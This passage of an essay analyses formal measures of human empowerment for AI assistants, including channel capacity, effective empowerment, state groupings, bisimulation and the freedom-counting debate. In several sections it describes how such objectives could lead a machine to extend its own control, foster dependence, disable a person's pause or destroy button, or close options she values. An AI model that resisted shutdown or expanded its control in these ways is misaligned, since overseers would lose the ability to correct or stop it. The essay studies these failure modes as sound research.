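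The threat against Elena can also enter the calculation through its consequences. Suppose her former partner would put her in hospital after a visit to any of the six forbidden places. A day later, she can be safe after an afternoon at home, safe after an afternoon at the library, or in hospital, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. That is less than 3 bits but, oddly, more than the 1 bit she would have if the six places didn't exist, because being in hospital counts as an outcome she can bring about. Similarly, if illegal actions stay on the list, a ban on women driving lowers a woman's score only through what the police do to women who drive.

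Tom has never heard of the pool, just as Cannell's typist has no idea which string unlocks the cryptocurrency. Not knowing that an option exists is different from being wrong about where it leads. A toddler at the top of the stairs knows she can crawl forward but doesn't know she will fall. A machine should use its own knowledge of falling to work out what will happen to her, but that doesn't mean it should count a trip to the pool among the actions available to Tom.

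Even "without help" is ambiguous. Tom might take a bus to the pool, relying on its driver to get there as Dana relies on her helper. If the driver counts as part of the town but the helper counts as help, only Tom appears independent.

Money also limits what people can do. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a 2026 paper on what makes something an agent, defines "feasible empowerment" as channel capacity over only the action sequences that an agent's starting budget allows. Suppose a woman can stay at home for free or spend £10 on a train ticket on each of two days, and each of the four sequences leads to a different outcome. Her empowerment is 2 bits if money is ignored, and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if only the sequences she can afford with £10 are counted. A limit based only on her starting budget would also rule out earning £20 on the first day and spending it on the second.

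### Speaking to an obedient machine

A person's score also depends on what the machines around her do, as with the robotic guard that may or may not open the cell door. Suppose a woman can bring about eight outcomes with her own hands, which gives her 3 bits. She also has a machine that does whatever she types and can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes, including those eight. If typing counts as an action, she has 10 bits. If the machine breaks down or stops obeying her, her score drops to 3 bits.

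There is some sense in counting a machine's abilities as part of the power of the person it obeys, since people count a loyal civil service as part of a minister's power. But doing so gives a machine that maximises the person's empowerment score a reason to extend its own control. Each new system it controls adds to what she can order it to do, so her score rises as long as it keeps obeying. Meanwhile, she may lose the ability to manage without it.

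Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe how a machine could create such options by committing itself to react in a fixed way to a labelled button or a spoken command, so that a simple human action sets off complex machine behaviour. They tested their measure of power, which counts attainable goals, in a small grid world where a locked door kept a simulated person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, so that the person could walk through by herself. It did this without guessing where she wanted to go. They also warn that a machine doing research for people might gain more power than those people do, because only the machine could understand some of the results.

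A person's dependence on a machine matters most when she wants to switch it off. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a person has more power with the machine's help than without it, and the machine decides whether to let her use a pause button and a destroy button. If her power is 100 bits with help and 90 without, and there is some real chance that she would destroy the machine, it leaves only the pause button working when the chance that she would press it is below about one in eleven, and disables both buttons when the chance is higher. The machine has a stronger reason to stop her from pausing it when its help adds more to her power.

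Heitzig and Potham suggest having the machine assume that it may break down or become corrupted, so that its objective also rewards what people could do without it. Engineers can estimate how often a machine fails, but a designer who worries about people becoming dependent on the machine might set the assumed rate higher than the real one.

### Giving one action several names

Channel capacity does not change when one action is split into several with exactly the same effects. For example, someone could list "press the switch" as one action, or list pressing it with the thumb and pressing it with the index finger separately. The capacity is the same either way if p(y|a) = p(y|b) for every outcome y, where a and b are the two ways of pressing.

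1. Moving all of b's probability onto a leaves every p(y) unchanged, and therefore H(Y), and it leaves H(Y|X) unchanged because a and b have equally uncertain results.
2. Every value of I(X;Y) that is possible with b on the list is therefore possible without it, and the reverse holds because b can have probability zero, so the maximum is the same.

The proof depends on taking the maximum. Some approximations instead assume that people act at random, as Du and colleagues do when they measure how widely random actions scatter the final states. The result then depends on how many of the listed actions have the same effect. Suppose the working lamp has nine "on" buttons and one "off" button. The eight extra buttons do nothing new, so its capacity is still 1 bit. But if the owner presses buttons at random, the light is on nine times in ten and the mutual information falls to 0.47 bits. The faulty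 lamp, with one button of each kind, still gives 0.53 bits, so it now ranks above the working lamp.

### What people could do and what they do

Channel capacity takes people's habits out of the score. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, put them back in. Their reason was partly practical: an assistant can collect data on how a person behaves, but not on how she would behave if she used her actions to convey as much information as possible. Their measure is the effective empowerment that Ellis and colleagues later cut down to a single step. In full, it is the average, over the person's and the assistant's actual behaviour, of

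Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the current state, γ is a discount factor, and s⁺ is a state drawn at random from the future, with later states less likely to come up. The mutual information is the average of

log [ P(s⁺ | sₜ, aₜ) / P(s⁺ | sₜ) ]

If knowing her action doesn't help to predict the future, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Myers and colleagues estimated this ratio by training neural networks to tell real pairs of present and future states from mismatched ones. One network takes the person's action as an input and another doesn't. The difference between their scores estimates the ratio's logarithm, up to a constant, and is used as the assistant's reward.

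The first experiments used a grid world where a simulated person had to reach a goal among blocks that the assistant could move. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as the earlier method of Du and colleagues. With more blocks, it did much better, while the earlier method did worse than a random assistant. Later experiments used the cooking game Overcooked, with a partner trained to imitate human play. In a cramped kitchen, the new assistant scored 91, a random one 69 and the earlier method 5. In another kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one too, although a second pot was nearly full. These results are good evidence that the method works at a larger scale than its predecessor, but none of the experiments involved real people.

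Myers and colleagues also proved that, for a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible wishes are spread evenly over all states of the world. The guarantee therefore holds on average across people who might want anything, which is weaker than a guarantee for a particular person.

The switch from possible to actual behaviour has a large effect on people with settled habits. Two women have lunch on a street with four cafés. Ruth picks one at random each day. Maria goes to the same café 97 days in 100 and to each of the others once. Each always gets to the café she chooses, so the mutual information is the entropy of her choices:

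- Ruth: log₂ 4 = 2 bits
- Maria: −0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.24 bits

Their channel capacity is the same, 2 bits. Suppose Maria's favourite café closes and she spreads her lunches evenly over the other three. Her channel capacity falls to 1.58 bits, but her effective empowerment rises from 0.24 bits to 1.58. A machine that maximised one-step effective empowerment would therefore have an incentive to close her favourite café.

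Maria might also avoid the other three cafés because her husband, now dead, forbade her to visit them for twenty years. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to describe people who stop wanting what they can't have. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less. The economist Amartya Sen argued that poor and oppressed people who have learned to expect little may report being content, so their contentment is a poor guide to how well off they are. Philosophers call wishes that have adjusted to such limits adaptive preferences.

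Effective empowerment isn't calculated from Maria's wishes, but it has the same weakness because her behaviour adapted along with them. Ending the ban immediately raised her channel capacity from 0 to 2 bits, but her effective empowerment only from 0 to 0.24. A machine that maximised effective empowerment would have gained little by ending the ban, and even less if she had adapted more thoroughly.

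The defence is that options Maria never uses may not matter to her. If she likes her café and has no interest in the others, it seems patronising to insist that she needs them. Myers and colleagues present their measure's focus on the states people want to reach as an advantage. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a person pursuing one of N equally likely goals needs at most log₂ N bits of her channel's capacity, so leaving some unused is not a failing. In their simulations, people who chose the best action for one of five goals used about 0.50 bits of an average capacity of 0.59 bits.

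This is a good reason not to worry about Maria's unused capacity, but it doesn't justify giving her a lower score than Ruth. If the other cafés don't matter to her, she gets what she wants as often as Ruth does, yet her effective empowerment is 1.76 bits lower. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that maximising the information in one's actions requires randomness, which one usually has to avoid to pursue a goal well.

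### Large menus and human error

Adding an option never lowers channel capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all ways of assigning probabilities to the options, including those that give the new option zero. In a deterministic world, k options with different outcomes give log₂ k bits, so a machine that maximises plain empowerment always chooses more distinct outcomes over fewer. A stair gate that only removes the option of going over the edge therefore can't raise a toddler's empowerment unless the calculation includes the chance that she falls by accident.

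Heitzig and Potham build mistakes into their measure. A person faces k options, each of which achieves a different possible goal, and picks the one she wants with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Here β is how reliably she picks what she wants. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost never makes a mistake. Their measure, individual power, is the logarithm of the sum of her chances of attaining each goal, with each chance raised to a power ζ greater than 1:

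I(k) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [ e^β / (e^β + k − 1) ]

The first term grows with the size of the menu and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), so the best size is

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, this gives about 6 options for β = 2 and about 19 for β = 3. For β = 2 the scores look like this:

| Options | Chance she gets what she wants | Individual power | Plain empowerment |
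|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

This is clearly better than a machine that gives people endless lists, but the supposedly best menu size still suits her poorly, since she picks the wrong option 40% of the time. Even knowing exactly how often she makes mistakes wouldn't settle which menu to offer, because the best size also depends on ζ. With ζ = 3 it falls to 3 options, and she gets what she wants 79% of the time. With ζ = 1.5 it rises to 13, and she gets what she wants 38% of the time.

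The formula also assumes an unsorted list. If she chooses from a single list of 36 books, she finds the one she wants 17% of the time at β = 2. If a catalogue first asks her to pick one of six subjects and then one of six books, she finds it 36% of the time, assuming she is equally reliable at both steps. A machine might do better to organise the options than to remove them. Duplicates again change the result. If a shop lists a red shirt and a blue shirt, she gets the red one she wants 88% of the time. Under the formula, listing the same blue shirt twice lowers this to 79%.

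Human mistakes also give a machine a reason to check its orders, unless it maximises plain empowerment. Heitzig and Potham consider someone who gives the wrong command 10% of the time and a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If the machine obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 89%. Asking for confirmation once raises the chance to 96%, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay.

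### What observation can settle

A visitor can fill in the table for Dana, Elena and Tom by checking which doors have steps, looking up the law on trespass, and asking Tom which places he knows. These facts don't determine which row a machine should use. Sometimes the machine's job does. If it is helping a council decide where to build ramps, there is good reason to count what people can reach without help. But when a general-purpose assistant has to choose between Dana and Elena, its job doesn't determine which row to use.

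Fear also comes in degrees. If Elena would go to the pool one day in a hundred, someone has to decide whether going counts as an option for her, and even a precise measurement of her fear wouldn't determine the cut-off.

Heitzig and Potham treat β, which measures how reliably people choose, as part of the model of human behaviour, separate from ζ and the other parameters they call normative. They suggest estimating it from observation, but an observer has to know what someone wanted before calling her choice a mistake. If Maria's three unusual lunches in a hundred are mistakes, her behaviour implies e^β = 97, and with ζ = 2 the best menu has 96 options. If she fancied a change, she made no mistakes, and nothing in the record sets an upper limit on β or the size of the menu. Asking her would help, but a machine that asks is learning what she wants. Heitzig and Potham also point to research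 that estimates mental workload from brain recordings. Such recordings might show when she is tired or distracted, but not which café she meant to visit.

Designers may also have reasons to depart from the facts. In their 2025 model, Heitzig and Potham assume that people expect the worst action a machine hasn't ruled out. They say they chose this assumption to encourage the machine to make binding promises, not for realism. If a survey showed that people are more trusting, putting its results into the model would weaken the machine's incentive to make such promises.

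## How states of the world are grouped

A machine with exact information about what Elena can bring herself to do would still need a rule for which results count as different. At the library she can sit by the window or by the door, and the machine could treat these as one outcome or two. Such a rule is called a partition, and it assigns every possible state of the world to exactly one group. The two rules in the table about Ann and Ben were partitions of the same small world. There are usually a great many possible partitions, with 115,975 for just ten states.

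### Merging and splitting

Merging groups can never raise empowerment when a person fixes her plan in advance. Let A be her actions, S the final state and g(S) the group that contains it. Anyone who knows the state also knows its group, so the information that the state carries about her actions has two parts:

I(A;S) = I(A;g(S)) + I(A;S|g(S))

Here I(A;g(S)) is the information an observer gets about her actions from the group alone, and I(A;S|g(S)) is the additional information from knowing the exact state. Neither can be negative, so I(A;g(S)) is at most I(A;S). Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds for every way of choosing the actions, so grouping states cannot increase the maximum either.

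Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the plain inequality isn't available when people react along the way, so the proof needs care there. Suppose a coin lands under a cup at step one, and a woman who has peeked calls out "heads" or "tails" just before someone lifts the cup at step two. Her call has no effect on the coin. But if the grouping merges the two states of the covered coin, her call predicts which side will show when the earlier groups didn't, and the closed-loop measure gives her 1 bit. If the grouping keeps those states apart, she gets 0. The remedy is to calculate the score as if she reacted only to differences the grouping keeps. Merging then can't raise the score.

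Splitting a group reverses a merge, so with a fixed plan it never lowers the score. It can raise the score only if the person can influence the difference between the new groups. Suppose a woman can leave a lamp on or off, which gives her 1 bit, and a speck of dust lies on the left or right half of the table. Splitting "lamp on" and "lamp off" by the speck's position gives four states.

- If a draught moves the speck at random, she still has 1 bit. The entropy of the final state rises to 2 bits, but 1 bit of uncertainty remains when an observer knows what she did.
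- If she can blow the speck to whichever side she likes, she has 2 bits.
- If she can blow it but it goes the wrong way one time in ten, she has about 1.53 bits.

The common complaint that empowerment counts every speck of dust is right only about specks that people can control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make a version of this complaint, saying that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle lies. Most dust drifts about regardless of what anyone does, so it adds nothing to anyone's score. But a speck that a person can push adds a full bit, as much as doubling the number of places she can go. If she has time to arrange twenty specks, they add 20 bits, while a free choice among a thousand careers adds about 10.

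### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this worry with an example small enough to count by hand. A person stands in a hub with four rooms around it, each of which is a possible goal for her. Once she enters a room, she stays there. The hub also has a board of seven switches, which all start off and aren't part of any goal. At each of three steps, she can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. The robot can either connect the switches and keep the rooms shut, or open the rooms and disconnect the switches.

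When only the switches work, she has eight distinguishable actions at each step, because trying a shut door has the same result as waiting. Three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths, or 9 bits. When only the rooms work, she can enter any of the four at step one, two or three, or never enter one, which makes 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment over whole paths therefore connects the switches and shuts her out of everything she might want.

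The score of 9 against 3.70 comes from the paper. The other rows in this table are new calculations on the same example.

| What counts as a different outcome | Only switches work | Only rooms work |
|---|---|---|
| The whole path (from the paper) | 512 outcomes, 9 bits | 13 outcomes, 3.70 bits |
| The end state (new arithmetic) | 64 outcomes, 6 bits | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits |
| Her location and how many switches are on at the end (new arithmetic) | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits |
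| Which goal she reached, if any (new arithmetic) | 1 outcome, 0 bits | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits |

The 64 end states are the boards with at most three switches on: one with none, 7 with one, 21 with two and 35 with three. The five end states are the hub and the four rooms. Ignoring the order of events narrows the gap, but the board still ranks higher. Merging boards with the same number of switches on reverses the ranking, even though that grouping isn't based on goals. Grouping by the goal she reached makes the board worthless.

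The paper is a preprint. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that Claude, an AI model, did the derivations and drafted the text while one of them steered and revised, and that they used further AI sessions to look for errors. The preprint status and the use of AI hardly matter for this example, because a reader can check the counts by hand.

The example assumes that the robot can't connect the switches and open the rooms at once. A robot that could do both would do both, and the person would lose nothing. But real assistants have limited time and attention, and the board represents anything that takes these up with a lot of harmless variety, such as a settings menu with two hundred options.

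A deeper objection is that nothing in the physics makes the board useless. A designer of light displays might care exactly which of the 64 patterns she leaves behind and have no use for the rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the switches worthless by leaving them out of the list of goals. That is legitimate in an example, but a machine in someone's house has no such list unless somebody supplies one.

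### Whole paths or end states

If the board has two switches instead of seven and nothing else changes, the choice between counting paths and counting end states reverses the ranking. The switches rank higher by paths, with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 (4.75 bits) to the rooms' 13 (3.70 bits). The rooms rank higher by end states, with 5 (2.32 bits) to the switches' 4 (2 bits).

Counting end states groups together all the paths that end in the same state, but there are good reasons to keep those paths separate. A woman who spends March in hospital and a woman who spends it at home may be in the same state on the first of April. Some goals also concern the path, such as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples of eating an apple after finishing the coffee and never entering a room.

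The number of possible paths can grow quickly even when little is at stake. A prisoner who can flip her light switch or leave it alone once a minute can produce 2⁶⁰ different paths in an hour, which is 60 bits. She has only 1 bit if we count end states, because the light ends up either on or off. A free woman who chooses one of a thousand destinations and travels there directly has about 10 bits whether we count paths or end states.

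One compromise is to record selected events in the state, such as whether she has ever entered the room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that any goal about a path becomes a goal about states once the state records enough history. Recording all of it would give the prisoner 60 bits again, so somebody has to choose which events are worth recording.

### Continuous worlds

Rooms and switches can be counted, but position is continuous. If a person could move to any exact point along a corridor, and a sensor recorded her position with perfect precision, she would have infinitely many possible outcomes and infinite empowerment. Either limited sensor resolution or noise makes the number of distinguishable outcomes finite.

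Suppose Iris can stop her wheelchair anywhere along a 10-metre corridor. Jo is confined to bed and can put a pen anywhere on a board one metre square. Each reaches the spot she aims for, and a sensor divides the corridor and the board into equal cells.

| Width of a cell | Iris | Jo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 outcomes, 3.32 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |
| 10 cm | 100 outcomes, 6.64 bits | 100 outcomes, 6.64 bits |
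| 1 cm | 1,000 outcomes, 9.97 bits | 10,000 outcomes, 13.29 bits |

Iris scores higher than Jo when the sensor is coarse, and Jo scores higher when it is fine. This is because making the cells ten times narrower adds 3.32 bits for Iris, who moves along a line, and 6.64 bits for Jo, who moves over a surface. Two people in corridors of different lengths would keep the same ranking, because both would gain the same amount. The philosopher Ian Carter has proposed equal units of space for a related purpose, measuring freedom.

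Noise seems a better candidate for a neutral answer because anyone can measure it. Suppose a person's position differs from the one she intended by a random error with a bell-shaped distribution. The standard formula for the capacity is then

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

where N is the variance of the error and P is the largest variance she can give to her intended positions. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) With P = 25 m², a typical error of 1 m gives 2.35 bits and one of 10 cm gives 5.64 bits.

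Measured noise limits how finely states can usefully be grouped. If Jo's hand trembles by a millimetre, distinguishing much smaller differences adds almost nothing to her measured empowerment, because she can't control them. But a grouping can be coarser than this limit. A machine that always uses the finest useful grouping gives a millimetre of pen stroke the same weight as a millimetre of corridor, so Jo scores far higher than Iris. Whether she should depends on what the two women can do with those millimetres.

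### Spread as a substitute for capacity

Channel capacity is also slow to compute in continuous worlds. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, wanted an assistant that could learn in real time alongside a person, so they replaced capacity with a measure of spread. Their program simulates N short futures with random actions, collects the final states and takes their variance. For a single coordinate, with final values s₁ to s_N and mean m, that is

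V = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − m)²

The assistant's reward is its ordinary reward for the task plus a constant times V.

Du and colleagues call this a proxy and say it assumes that noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the signal. The proxy has some justification under those assumptions, because when P is much larger than N, the capacity in the formula above is close to ½ log₂(P/N), which rises with the variance P. Outside that case, variance can be a poor guide to capacity. Suppose random actions are equally likely to lead to each available point and there is no noise.

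| Points the person can reach | Variance | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points, 10 m apart | 25 m² | 1 bit |
| 100 points in a row, 1 cm apart | about 0.08 m² | 6.64 bits |

Variance is higher for the two distant points by a factor of 300, while empowerment is higher for the hundred close ones. Variance isn't obviously the worse measure here. If the two points are the kitchen and the garden and the hundred all lie on one rug, most people would rather have the kitchen and the garden. But someone who uses variance for this reason is judging which differences matter by distance, not estimating empowerment.

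Variance also depends on units. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 but doesn't change the variance of a tilt angle, so the choice of units determines how much position counts relative to tilt. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change capacity. The published algorithm also "flattens" the final states before taking the variance. If this means pooling all the coordinates in one list, then ten simulations that all end at the point (0, 10) produce ten 0s and ten 10s, which have a variance of 25. Taking the variance of each coordinate separately would avoid this, since both variances would be 0.

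A larger problem is that spread can come from chance as well as from choice. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with *AvE* (2020), one reviewer asked what the proxy would lead a robotic wheelchair to do at a road. A user who takes the pedestrian crossing will almost certainly reach the other side, while jaywalking can end in many ways, so jaywalking has the higher variance. Capacity would subtract the spread caused by traffic. Du and colleagues accepted the point and listed noise that varies between states as one of the proxy's limitations. Another reviewer asked how the description of the state affects the proxy, and thought it too strong to call the method an application of empowerment.

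The experiments were an early attempt to help real people in this way. Du and colleagues began with a simulated person in a grid world, trapped by blocks that only a robot could move. They could count distinct end states directly in this world, and they included the positions of the blocks as well as the person's. When the person was trapped in the centre, a robot that tried to infer her goal from all possible spaces succeeded in only 50% of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. The robot that counted end states and the one that used the proxy both succeeded in every trial, but she needed an average of 4.8 steps with the first and 6.71 with the second. When the robot had only two candidate goals and one was right, inferring the goal worked every time and took 2.57 steps.

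Du and colleagues then tested the proxy in a game in which a pilot and an artificial copilot share control of a lunar lander. Twenty people landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained on the proxy and 17% of the time with one trained without it (p < 0.0001). Participants also rated their control over the lander higher with the proxy-trained copilot (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Some said the copilot steadied the lander but reduced their control of the side thrusters.

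This is good evidence that rewarding spread can help people manage an unstable craft, but it isn't much evidence about empowerment, because nobody computed the lander's channel capacity. The copilot's design also took goals into account, since its reward included landing at the right site and it received the pilot's last twenty inputs.

### What a person can perceive

Some researchers hope to find a grouping that no designer has to choose. The oldest candidate is perception, which the 2005 paper relied on. Salge and colleagues connect the idea to Oesterreich, who argued that people should act so that different actions have perceivably different outcomes.

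Perception doesn't divide the world into separate groups. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce described several hundred cups of coffee, each very slightly sweeter than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first from the last. If cups that taste the same must share a group, all of them end up in one group, even the first and last. To divide them into several groups, someone has to draw lines between cups that taste the same.

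A designer can avoid setting boundaries between groups of states by treating the person's senses as a noisy channel, in which each cup produces various sensations with various probabilities. The mathematics of capacity applies equally well to such a channel. But the probabilities depend on whether she sips or gulps, how long she takes and whether she is paying attention, so the designer must still decide which conditions to assume.

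What people notice also depends on what they are doing. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe how people follow two colliding marbles but treat a spilling pile of marbles as a single mass, and how someone deciding where to go for lunch ignores the muscle movements needed to walk there. They explain this partly by limited attention and partly by the task at hand. They describe an ontology, a way of sorting things into kinds, as "in the mind of the beholder", but say the sorting isn't arbitrary, since cups and bowls share properties whoever is looking.

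A perceptual grouping distinguishes states according to a person's sense organs, attention and current aims. What her sense organs can detect is a matter of fact, but a grouping based on them would still distinguish the positions of every switch on the board, because she can see them all. A grouping based on her aims might ignore the switches, but a machine that used it would have to find out what she wants.

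A perceptual score also leaves out effects that people care about but never witness, such as how their money helps a hospital abroad. A display that showed a woman every speck she had moved would, like Cannell's mirror, raise her score without giving her more influence over the world.

### What a trained model represents

A newer idea is to learn the grouping through training. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) concludes that, even before anyone specifies a task, representations learned through empowerment keep only the aspects of the world relevant to control. A representation here is a neural network's internal summary of what it observes, so two states with the same summary are in effect in the same group.

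This approach handles the drifting dust, since an agent has no reason to represent what it can't influence. It doesn't handle the board, because switches that respond to a person are relevant to control however little she cares about them, so a representation of this kind should keep all seven. If the representation comes from a period when the rooms were shut, there is no basis for distinguishing them.

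That could matter a great deal for an assistant. Dana can't reach four of the places in her town without help. A representation trained on what she can control today might omit the differences between those places, and an assistant that relied on it would then calculate no benefit from building her a ramp. Training on what she could control with a ramp would fix this, but someone would have to decide which improvements to include. The distinctions a representation keeps depend on what a particular agent can control, with particular actions, in the training environments.

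Other training methods favour different details of the world. A network trained to reproduce images pixel by pixel reduces its error more by getting a large wall right than by getting a small warning light right. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) reports that maximising empowerment is sensitive to how the agent represents the world, and treats the interplay between the two as an open question. One would expect this sensitivity if the representation determines which outcomes count as different.

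### What the dynamics make equivalent

The most principled candidate groups states only by how the world behaves, without reference to the agent's senses or training. Klyubin and colleagues proposed something similar for the situations an agent starts from. They look for the simplest grouping that preserves all the empowerment the agent would have if it knew its situation exactly. Suppose a light switch has normal wiring in half of all rooms and reversed wiring in the other half. An agent has 0 bits of influence over what it will see if it doesn't know which kind of room it is in, and 1 bit if it does. The grouping must therefore separate the two kinds of wiring, but it can ignore the wallpaper. However, the calculation takes the agent's sensors as given, and if they didn't report the light, the grouping could ignore the wiring too.

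Computer scientists call a general version of this idea bisimulation. A partition of states into groups is a bisimulation if, for every action, any two states in the same group have the same probability of leading to each group. Someone who knows only the current group can then predict future groups as well as someone who knows the exact state.

The bisimulation condition alone does little to determine which grouping to use. It holds when all states of the world are in one group, because every action then leads from that group back to itself with certainty, but this makes everyone's empowerment zero. It also holds when each state has its own group. To get a useful grouping between these extremes, one must first name some differences that the grouping must keep, and then look for the coarsest bisimulation that keeps them. In reinforcement learning, these are usually differences in reward,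 which are value judgements by design.

The board shows how much depends on this first step. The scores below are again new arithmetic and count end states.

| Differences the grouping must keep | Only switches work | Only rooms work |
|---|---|---|
| Which room she is in | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Which switches are on | 6 bits | 0 bits |
| Both | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |

The dynamics are the same in every row, and each grouping is a proper bisimulation. Someone who wants the rooms to come first has to specify at the start that rooms matter and switches don't. They could also do this by listing goals, but then splitting one goal into two changes the score.

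After that first step, bisimulation limits which other states can be grouped together. If it matters whether a house burns down, the grouping must also separate a stove left on from one turned off, because the two lead to a fire with different probabilities. A designer who distinguished fire from no fire but merged the two stove states would be making a mistake that can be shown from the facts. Bisimulation therefore rules out some groupings as inconsistent, which perception and training don't do systematically.

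The exact condition is too strict for most real systems, though. Two stoves that start fires with probabilities of 0.0010 and 0.0011 a year would go in separate groups, and so would nearly any two states of a real house. Approximate versions merge states whose probabilities differ by less than some tolerance. A tolerance of 0.0005 merges these two stoves but keeps both apart from a stove that never starts a fire. A tolerance of 0.002 merges all three, so choosing it means treating a risk of about one in a thousand as small enough to ignore.

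## Whether options can be counted without judging their worth

Choosing a tolerance that treats a small risk of fire the same as no risk is a judgment about which risks matter. Political philosophers and economists face a similar problem when they try to measure how much freedom a person has. Some think they can measure her options without asking what the options are worth, while others think such a measure means little until someone has decided which options matter.

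People do compare amounts of freedom. In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin said there were valid reasons for calling the average subject of the King of Sweden a good deal freer than the average citizen of Spain or Albania, as the European Liberal Forum's *Liberal Read 19 Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023) recounts. But he warned that possible actions aren't separate objects, like apples, that can be listed completely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, later theorists who think freedom is valuable as such need some way to measure it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had no such need, because he took talk of equal or maximal freedom as shorthand for a list of particular freedoms, chosen on the basis of other values.

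### A theorem that leads to counting

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus, or sets of available options, by the freedom they offer. They proposed three conditions:

- **Indifference between single-option sets.** All menus with one option offer the same freedom, because none of them leaves a choice.
- **Strict monotonicity.** A menu of two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
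- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ranks at least as high as B exactly when A ∪ {x} ranks at least as high as B ∪ {x}.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking meets all three conditions. It ranks a menu with more options above a menu with fewer, and treats menus of equal size as tied. They themselves called this principle "naive".

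1. Menus of equal size tie. For menus of one option, this is the indifference condition. Now suppose that all menus of n options tie, and take two menus, A and B, with n + 1 options each. If they share an option, remove it from both. What remains are two menus of n options, which tie, so by independence A and B tie too. If A and B share nothing, swap one of A's options for one of B's. The resulting menu shares an option with A and another with B, so it ties with both, and A therefore ties with B.
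2. Larger menus rank higher. Take any menu, pick one of its options, a, and let x be a new option. By strict monotonicity, {a, x} ranks above {a}. Add the rest of the menu to both, one option at a time. By independence the order never changes, so the menu with x ranks above the menu without it.

The proof is sound, so anyone who objects to counting options has to reject one of its conditions, usually independence. Suppose Nina can get to work only by train and Olga only in a blue car. The indifference condition implies that they have equal freedom of choice. Now suppose each can also use a red car. Independence implies that they are still equally free, although Nina can now choose between a train and a car while Olga can choose only the colour of her car.

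One response is to reject independence, on the grounds that a new option adds less freedom when it resembles one the person already has. Another is to keep all three conditions and treat "going by car" as a single option, in which case Olga gained nothing. The theorem is compatible with both responses because it assumes a list of options and doesn't specify how to draw one up.

In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a new rule that accounts for similarity. It sorts a menu into the smallest possible number of groups in which all members are similar to one another, then counts the groups. Under this rule, Nina has two groups and Olga has one. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, showed that only this rule satisfies the indifference condition and two conditions about similarity. In Luce's coffee example, if each of 300 cups tastes the same only as its immediate neighbours, the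 rule sorts them into 150 pairs instead of merging them all into one group. But someone still has to decide which options are similar, and a woman who hires out wedding cars may well think a red car and a blue one are not.

### Traffic lights in London and Tirana

The best-known argument against counting comes from Charles Taylor's *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979). Communist Albania had abolished religion and Britain had not, but London probably had far more traffic lights per head than Tirana, the Albanian capital. Only some people practise a religion in public, and only occasionally, while nearly everyone in a city has to stop at lights every day. Traffic lights may well have restricted more acts in London than the ban on religion did in Tirana. Taylor thought it absurd to conclude that Albania was the freer country. People care more about worship than about driving through a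 junction without stopping, so in his view any sensible judgement about freedom relies on some idea of which purposes are significant.

Suppose a Londoner stops at 42 red lights a week and an Albanian believer misses one religious service. If we count restricted acts, the Londoner is less free by 42 to 1. To rank the believer as less free, we'd have to give a missed service more than 42 times the weight of a red light.

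A defender of counting can reply that Taylor compares two restrictions rather than the two countries as a whole. The Albanian government also restricted travel, speech and much else, so a complete count might still show that Britain had more freedom. *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom*, part of an argument among libertarians, includes one passage that takes it as obvious that Albanians had less liberty, whether or not anyone can put a figure on it, and another that objects that a simple count would treat following one's conscience in religion as no more important than counting grass in the garden.

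The reply preserves the verdict on Albania, but it doesn't show that counting works. We can imagine a country exactly like Britain except that it bans worship and has no traffic lights. If traffic lights restrict more acts than the ban does, a count would rank this country as freer than Britain, and hardly anyone would agree.

### Carter's case for leaving values out

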